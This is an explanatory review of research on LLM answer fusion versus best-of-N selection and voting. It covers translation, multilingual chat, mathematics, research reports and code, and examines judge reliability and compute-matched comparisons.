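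GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult open-ended prompts in 11 languages. When Command A both wrote the five candidates and fused them, fusion had a higher win rate than best-of-N in nine languages. Its lead averaged 3.8 percentage points across all 11 languages and was largest in English, at 9.6 points. Fusion trailed by 3.5 points in Chinese and slightly in Arabic. When the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B wrote the candidates, fusion led in every language, by 8.0 points on average.

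In translation from English into ten languages, fusion beat best-of-N by 3.7 points on XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality metric. For German, Russian and Chinese, it even beat oracle selection among the five candidates, by 0.8 points in Chinese.

The largest difference was on geography questions in five languages, which Khairi and colleagues used to build training data. Five different models each wrote one answer:

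| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Command A alone | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone, the best single model | 48.9% |
| Best-of-5 | 49.8% |
| Fused by Command A | 58.6% |

Command A was the weakest of the five on these questions, so its own knowledge can't explain the fused answers' accuracy. However, the reward model was a weak baseline here, since its choices were barely better than always taking DeepSeek's answer. The published table doesn't include a majority vote or oracle selection, which would have been useful comparisons.

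Khairi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on either the fused or the selected answers. The 111-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 46.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash when trained on fused answers and 43.8% when trained on selected ones. On new geography questions the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%, so most of the fused answers' 8.8-point lead in the training data did not carry over. A 7-billion-parameter model gained slightly in translation from fused data but lost 0.7 points of win rate on open-ended prompts.

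Fusion needed a large fusor. It did poorly with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and models that small were more useful for rating candidates than for fusing them. Replacing a 27-billion-parameter fusor with Command A raised the win rate by 5.5 points. Fusion and best-of-N both improved with larger pools up to about seven samples, after which their gains levelled off. On school mathematics problems in seven languages, best-of-N beat fusion in six and averaged 92.3%, compared with 91.5% for fusion.

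### Can the judge be trusted?

All the win rates above are GPT-4o's preferences, and they depend on which answers are compared. When GPT-4o compared the fused and selected answers directly on the Command A pools, it preferred the fused answer 51% of the time and the selected one 41%, with the rest tied. It preferred fusion in every language, including Chinese and Arabic, where fusion had done worse against Gemini.

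The large model fine-tuned on fused answers had a higher win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash than the one fine-tuned on selected answers in all 11 languages. But in direct comparisons between the two, judged by GPT-4o, the model trained on selected answers won in nine of the 11 languages, by 51% to 49% on average. The 2.5-point gain from fused training data is therefore weak evidence that it produces a better model.

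A judge's preference for fuller answers could also favour fusion. In one example from Khairi and colleagues, a user asks whether a comedian benefits from talking to the audience, and the fused answer arranges points from four models under six headings. A judge may rate that answer higher than a reader who wanted a short reply would. Leaving out ties, fused answers won 55% of direct comparisons for the Command A pools and 64% for the Aya pools. If fused and selected answers were equally useful, a mild preference for length could produce the first figure, but the second would require a strong one. To tell whether fused answers win because they are more useful or because they are longer, researchers would need people, or several different judges, to compare fused and selected answers of the same length.

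The result against the oracle has a different weakness. Khairi and colleagues used XCOMET-XL both to pick the oracle's choice, the highest-scoring candidate, and to grade the fused translation. This makes the oracle hard to beat, because any error that overrates one of the five candidates can raise the oracle's score. But a human translator might have picked a different candidate and preferred it to the fused version. Khairi and colleagues cite an estimate that a 0.8-point difference on this metric matches human preference about 74% of the time.

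### What happens when the compute is equal?

FusioN and best-of-N received the same number of samples, but FusioN used more compute. If every answer is 1,000 tokens long, Aya writes 5,000 tokens with 8 billion parameters, and Command A then reads those tokens and writes at least 1,000 more with 111 billion. Assuming compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the fusion step uses about 17 times as much as generating the whole pool. Command A could have written six answers of its own with that compute, so a fair comparison would be between the fused answer and one selected from those six, rather than one selected from Aya's answers.

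Khairi and colleagues found that over 80% of the characters in the fused answers matched text in the Aya candidates, so the fusor made some use of them. But that figure includes short strings that any two answers on a subject might share, so it probably overstates the copying.

When Command A both writes and fuses the candidates, fusing five answers roughly doubles the compute, so best-of-N could instead use about ten samples. The extra samples might not help much, because the gains from best-of-N flatten beyond seven. In German and Chinese, though, fusion and best-of-N performed similarly with larger candidate pools.

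Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, gave every method four model calls. Their method, generative self-aggregation, spends three calls on candidates and one on fusing them. Majority voting uses all four for candidates. In the third method, the model writes three candidates and then picks one. These are the results with GPT-4o mini:

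| Task | Single answer | Vote among four | Pick one of three | Fuse three | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.5 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.1 | 40.4 | 38.4 | 42.2 | 56.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 73.2 | – | 72.6 | 74.2 | 78.6 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 48.0 | – | 50.2 | 55.9 | 61.7 |

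Fusion has its clearest lead on open-ended requests, where the win rates are corrected for length. The lead depends on the model, and with Llama 3 8B, fusion scored 29.3 on AlpacaEval, compared with 29.1 for picking the best candidate. On tasks with right answers, fusion was about as good as voting or a little better, and it stayed below the oracle on every task in the table.

Fusion and selection use the same number of calls, but the selector is weak because the language model picked among its own answers without any training as a judge. The experiment shows that such a model is better at fusing than at picking, but not that fusion beats a good reward model. The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of compute, since the last call processes all the candidates. Llama 3 8B did best with five candidates and slightly worse with more, perhaps because it handles long inputs poorly.

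Li and colleagues also sorted the GPQA and MBPP results for Llama 3 8B by how many of the three candidates were correct. When all three were correct, fusing and picking both succeeded consistently. Fusing was slightly ahead when two were correct, and its lead grew when only one was. Fusing also solved some problems for which all three candidates were wrong. Li and colleagues interpret this as building a correct solution from incorrect ones, but, as with trained fusors, the model may have solved those problems by itself.

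### Fusing compared with starting afresh

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve*, tested that explanation by giving the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each problem without its pool of four candidate solutions. The problems came from two 2025 mathematics competitions.

| Correct candidates | Fused answer | Fresh solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
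| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Fresh solutions get more accurate down the table because harder problems produce more pools without a correct answer. In those pools, the fusor was right 15.5% of the time, but a fresh attempt was right almost twice as often, so on balance the candidates did harm. The candidates clearly helped when two or more were correct. When only one was correct, the average gain over a fresh solution was large but inconsistent across problems and not statistically significant.

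When all candidates were wrong and the fused answer was wrong too, it repeated one of the candidates' answers 85% of the time on one competition and 89% on the other. Fresh solutions reached the same wrong answers only 37% and 51% of the time. But copying may not fully explain the lost accuracy, because showing the model solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 points. The fusor also averaged only 1,737 tokens for these pools, compared with 8,310 for a fresh solution, and took about a quarter of the time. Telling the fusor to work through the problem as carefully as it would without candidates might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

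The fusor can combine information from different candidates when it has to. In a constructed task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong candidates each contained one of them. The fusor was right 76.7% of the time, while a fresh attempt was never right. There is little sign that it combined information on the competition problems. In pools with at least two correct candidates, a fusor that saw the full solutions was only 0.8 points more accurate, after a stricter rescoring, than one that saw just the final answers, so it may mostly be selecting an answer in such pools.

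Voting averaged higher than fusion when at least two candidates were correct, although the difference was not statistically significant, and far lower otherwise. On these figures, voting is the better policy only if most pools contain at least two correct answers: more than 68% of pools if the rest contain none, or more than 88% if the rest contain one. A reward model could do better than both, but Farmanfarmaian didn't test one. To beat fusion when only one candidate is correct, it would have to pick that candidate more than 67% of the time.

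These results come from one small model that was not trained to fuse answers, tested on 60 problems with every candidate cut off at its first answer. The harm from all-wrong pools was only narrowly statistically significant. Larger or trained fusors may do better, but they need the same control before anyone can attribute any gain to the candidates.

### Do fused research reports keep the best parts?

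Long research answers should suit fusion best, because they contain many separable points. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, using the 100 research tasks of the DRACO benchmark without web access. Three models each wrote a candidate answer to every task. In direct fusion, Grok 4.6 read the three candidates and wrote a new answer. In the two-stage "council", Grok first wrote an analysis of the candidates' claims, conflicts, calculations and sources, and a second call wrote the answer from that analysis without seeing the candidates. A separate language model, DeepSeek Flash, scored the answers against a detailed list of criteria.

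| Answer | Score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 | 8,266 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 24,035 |
| Direct fusion | 69.1 | 52,584 |
| Council | 71.0 | 70,413 |
| Best candidate for each task (oracle) | 72.4 | – |

Direct fusion scored below Claude, the best single model. The council scored 0.5 points above Claude, which is within the margin of error, so Claude did about as well with a third of the output tokens. The token counts for the fused answers include the three candidates. The council beat the best candidate on 42 of the 100 tasks, but choosing the best candidate on every task (oracle selection) scored higher on average.

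The criteria reveal where the material went. The next table sorts the desirable ones by how many candidates met them:

| Criteria met by | Number of criteria | Also met by direct fusion | Also met by the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three candidates | 1,585 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Two candidates | 582 | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One candidate | 419 | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| No candidate | 933 | 2.4% | 2.3% |

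Together, the three candidates met 73.5% of the criteria. The average candidate met 60.0%, direct fusion 62.9% and the council 65.5%. Fusion gathered material from several answers but lost about half of the points that only one candidate made, which are the main reason to fuse answers.

Two of the tasks show fusion at its best and worst. For a report on New Zealand's structural steel market, the council combined one candidate's employment table with another's warning about how to treat unofficial figures. Its answer scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best candidate. For a question about insuring investigative journalists, two candidates said clearly whether the budget was sufficient, but the council hedged on this and did not rank the insurers. Its answer scored 57.4, lower than all three candidates. Some of that caution may have been justified, since the judge could not check the facts.

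It is unclear whether the extra analysis stage helps. The council scored 1.87 points above direct fusion over all 100 tasks, but the provider's records give two different version labels for Grok. On the 68 tasks where both methods ran under the same label, the council scored 1.69 points below direct fusion, so it led by about 9.4 points on the other 32. A difference between versions could explain the council's whole lead, although Wu and colleagues made this split only after collecting the results, and the labels don't prove that the model itself changed. The council's two fusion calls also used three times as many output tokens as direct fusion's single call.

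A second judge scored 30 of the tasks and also rated the council higher than direct fusion, by 2.8 points on average. The two judges agreed on whether the council or direct fusion gave the better answer for 22 of the 30 tasks, but when the council was compared with Claude, they agreed for only 18. Their scores for the same answer differed by 3.5 points on average, more than most of the differences between the leading methods. The council's answers were also longer than those of direct fusion, at 4,746 words against 4,101, and no separate test checked whether the judges favoured longer answers.

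### One strong model or several different ones

A pool of answers from several models is more varied, but it usually includes weaker answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) measured both effects in layered fusion and found that variety and model quality each improved results when the other was held constant. However, searching for different models tended to bring in poor ones, and fusing several samples from the single best model gave better results across various benchmarks. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that answers from several different models gave consistently better results.

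Khairi and colleagues found that fusion had a larger advantage over best-of-N when the candidates came from different models. On 1,000 prompts in ten languages, fusing one answer from each of five models gave a win rate of 65.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 61.0% for best-of-N on the same pool. With five samples from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the figures were 59.0% and 58.9%. Replacing one of the five models with a much smaller version lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points, while removing Kimi K2 lowered it by 2.5.

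This does not quite test the rival claim, which concerns the strongest model available. Khairi and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as weaker than Command A on this benchmark. They also sampled the mixed pool's answers at a low temperature, which makes repeated samples from one model very similar. If the DeepSeek samples used the same setting, the fusor had little to combine. In their other experiment, fusion got its 3.8-point lead from five Command A samples drawn at a higher temperature.

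OpenRouter's Fusion API, a commercial service released in June 2026, sends a prompt to several models and has another model combine the answers. According to Data Science Dojo's *OpenRouter Fusion API*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% on DRACO by itself and 65.5% when fused with itself. A panel of cheaper models scored 64.7%. The self-fusion result suggests that a second pass over one model's own answers can help as much as combining different models. It lacks the control that Farmanfarmaian used, so part of the gain may come from using more compute.

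When one model is clearly the best available, it is safer to draw all the candidates from that model, provided its samples differ enough. Mixing candidates from several models makes more sense when the models are about equally good and fail on different prompts.

### Which tasks favour fusion?

For long open-ended text, fusion is a reasonable default if a large fusor is available and no single model dominates. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) runs four differently organized reasoning procedures on the same model and adapts the last step to the task. For difficult finance questions, that step merges the four answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the merged answer scored 39.3 out of 100, compared with 34.4 for the best single procedure. With the older Gemini 3 Pro, merging gained only half a point. The comparison did not include selection by a reward model. For tasks where voting doesn't apply, *KARL*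 (2026), a report on agents that search for information, also uses a model that reads all the answers and writes a new one.

The strongest evidence that a fused answer can beat every candidate comes from translation, perhaps because a better phrase from one version often fits into another without changing the rest. However, fusion beat the oracle, which always picks the best candidate, in only three of ten languages. The experiment compared fusion with selection by a general-purpose reward model, and a quality model trained on translations might have come much closer to the oracle.

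For exact answers, selection is usually the better starting point. Kankariya and Arık used it for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, where a language model read the reasoning of four candidates and picked one answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this scored 49.9%, compared with 48.4% for the best single procedure and 46.0% for a vote among 16 ordinary samples. A perfect selector would have scored 56.0%. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) adds that selectors are easier to train, because developers can check every candidate once in advance, whereas each fused answer needs a new check. It also cites a finding that fused answers often copy one candidate. Fusion is most attractive when some candidates are correct but too few to win a vote, and no reliable verifier exists.

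A developer can run candidate programs and compare what they do. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs each candidate on a set of inputs and votes on the outputs, so two programs can agree even if their code looks different. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, single samples from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were right 37.7% of the time. An earlier method that groups programs by behaviour reached 52.7% with 64 samples, and voting on outputs did at least about as well. The test inputs came from the benchmark, however, and a developer would not have them in practice. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fusing three programs changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.8 points compared with a single answer, depending on the model. The budgets are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer can use both methods by adding the fused program to the pool and testing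 it like the others.
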